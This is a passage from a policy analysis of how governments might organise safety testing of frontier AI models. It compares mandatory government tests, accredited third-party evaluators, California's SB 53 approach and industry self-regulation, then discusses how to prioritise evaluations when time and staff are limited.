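The centre's chain of command is changing too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials will move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office is the one that refused to release the framework. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

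Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, or that findings could change to suit the technology industry. Others argue that placing the centre closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. This second argument has some merit, because the centre has no permanent leader and therefore little influence to lose, and its findings are more likely to affect decisions if they reach the president's advisers directly.

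Still, Congress could give the centre more money without changing whom it answers to. A president may want a popular product to launch on time or a rival country's model to look unsafe, and staff who work beside his advisers will find it harder to report an unwelcome result. The risk of political pressure would be smaller if the centre fixed its tests and thresholds before it saw a model, published its results on a set timetable, and had a director whom the White House could not dismiss at will.

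### Four ways to organise the testing

In car safety, the US government runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets standards. Proposals for AI divide these jobs differently.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government tests | The legislature | Taxpayers | Officials may favour their own country's companies |
| Accredited evaluators | A federal clearinghouse | Developers, through fees | Evaluators depend on industry's money |
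| California's approach | Developers test first, then officials check | Developers and taxpayers | Developers design the practices and supply most of the evidence |
| Industry body | Its members | Its members | Members judge themselves and can exclude rivals |

**Mandatory government tests.** Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes legally required government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies and qualified third parties would continue to run their own tests, and outside scrutiny would increase with the risk. New laws would give officials graduated powers in advance, from demanding information to restricting access to computing power. The plan would let officials halt frontier releases by mid-2027, according to Constantin's *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (2026).

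The best argument for this arrangement is that only a government can combine secret information about threats with the power to stop a release. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argues that the AI sector cannot save itself. An admission from inside the industry deserves some weight, though Microsoft may also benefit from the requirement. It would apply to "frontier-defining" models, so a company whose own models stayed slightly behind the frontier could release them while its rivals waited. Microsoft also wants industry to help with implementation from the start, which could give companies influence over the tests of their own models even if governments kept the final say.

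Mandatory tests need far more capacity than voluntary ones. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year, each test takes a team 30 days, and a centre has two teams. The teams can test about 24 models a year. The other 16 would go on sale untested under a voluntary system, but would have to wait under a mandatory one. The queue would then grow by 16 models a year, and officials would face pressure to shorten the tests. In this example, the government would need four teams to make testing mandatory without a permanent backlog. It would also need secure laboratories and access to versions of the models without safeguards.

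**Accredited evaluators.** AI companies currently either test their own models or choose the outsiders who do. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes this as the central conflict of interest. An evaluator that gives an unfavorable verdict may not be hired again. A company could also hire several evaluators and publish only the best result. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem, and their mistakes are independent, a company that hires five has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean result.

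The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, pay them from industry fees and assign one to each audit. If audits were assigned at random among ten equally qualified firms, each firm would have a one-in-ten chance of getting a company's next audit, whatever it concluded in the last. The clearinghouse could also draw on more specialists than a government centre can hire at public salaries.

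The fees are opt-in, however, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because Supreme Court rulings, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have newly constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure. A public list of auditors and a random draw would at least make interference easier to spot.

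The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors for the classified benchmark, working between the developers and the agencies that make the decisions. These centres have secure buildings and trained staff, already hold defence contracts and take no money from AI developers. Using them is probably the quickest way to get a second opinion on the NSA's tests. But they depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the government than of industry.

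Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Developers know their models best and already have full access, so the state gets information early and at low cost. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

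SB 53's weak point is verification. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, officials may enforce the law only in egregious cases. It cites the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

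Even a small staff could deter false claims by repeating a few randomly chosen tests. If a company reports 20 results, one of them false, and officials repeat three, they have a 15% chance of checking the false one. To make lying unprofitable on average, the fine would then have to be about seven times what the company gained by it. Officials would also need access to the model and people who understand the tests, and those people are in demand. The Carnegie report discloses that two of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. Another has joined California's emergency services office.

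In the autumn of 2026 the White House launched a task force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

The members of such a body already have the models, the computing power and many of the best engineers, which the others lack. The body could revise a test within weeks and let companies warn each other about incidents in confidence. American stockbrokers also have a self-regulatory body, but it works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired. An AI body without a comparable supervisor could set standards that its members already meet and that newcomers can't afford to meet. It would also have no power over companies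 that refused to join. President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" in September, but ABC News reports that his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

A country can use different arrangements for different tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes evaluations developed by governments, by governments with contractors, by grant-funded third parties and by AI companies, and proposes nine criteria for choosing among developers. Under that approach, a government could keep tests that need secret threat information in-house and hire contractors to build practice networks for hacking tests. Universities could study manipulation with public grants, and companies could run routine checks, with outsiders repeating a random sample. The government would still need some of its own experts, because officials will struggle to recognize a badly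 run test if they can't run it themselves.

### What to test first when resources are short

France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, has written advice for evaluators who lack time, computing power, access or expertise. As AISI summarises it, evaluators should first work out which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests, run deeper tests only where those find something, and state the limits of their work when they report it.

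Asking whether a test could change a decision can save the most effort. Suppose a model's predecessor was already good enough at biology to require the strictest safeguards, and officials will require them for the new model whatever it scores. Another biology test would not affect that decision, so the testers should spend their time trying to break the safeguards. By the same reasoning, a model whose developer plans to publish the weights should be among the first tested, because the developer cannot undo the release if later tests find a problem.

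Light tests help a centre decide how to divide its remaining time. Suppose it has 400 working days for ten new models, two of which are dangerous, and a light test takes 10 days and a deep one 100. If it skips the light tests, it can examine four models in depth, and a random choice of four will include 0.8 dangerous ones on average. If it gives all ten a light test, it has time for only three deep ones. But if each dangerous model has an 80% chance of ranking among the three riskiest in the light tests, the centre will examine an average of 1.6 dangerous models in depth, twice as many as without the light tests.

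A quick test may not show what a model can do, so a low score should move a model down the list without clearing it. The centre should also spend a few days testing models that look harmless, to find out how often the quick test is wrong.

Governments can save more time by sharing results. If all ten members of the international network ran the same ten-day test on a new model, they would spend 100 days in total to get roughly the same result. Two members could instead run it independently, compare their findings and pass them to the others through the confidential channels that ISED recommends for trusted bodies, which would free 80 days for other work. Microsoft similarly proposes that governments recognise each other's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent. Governments could do this without publishing any test items, but each would have to show the others how it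 tests.
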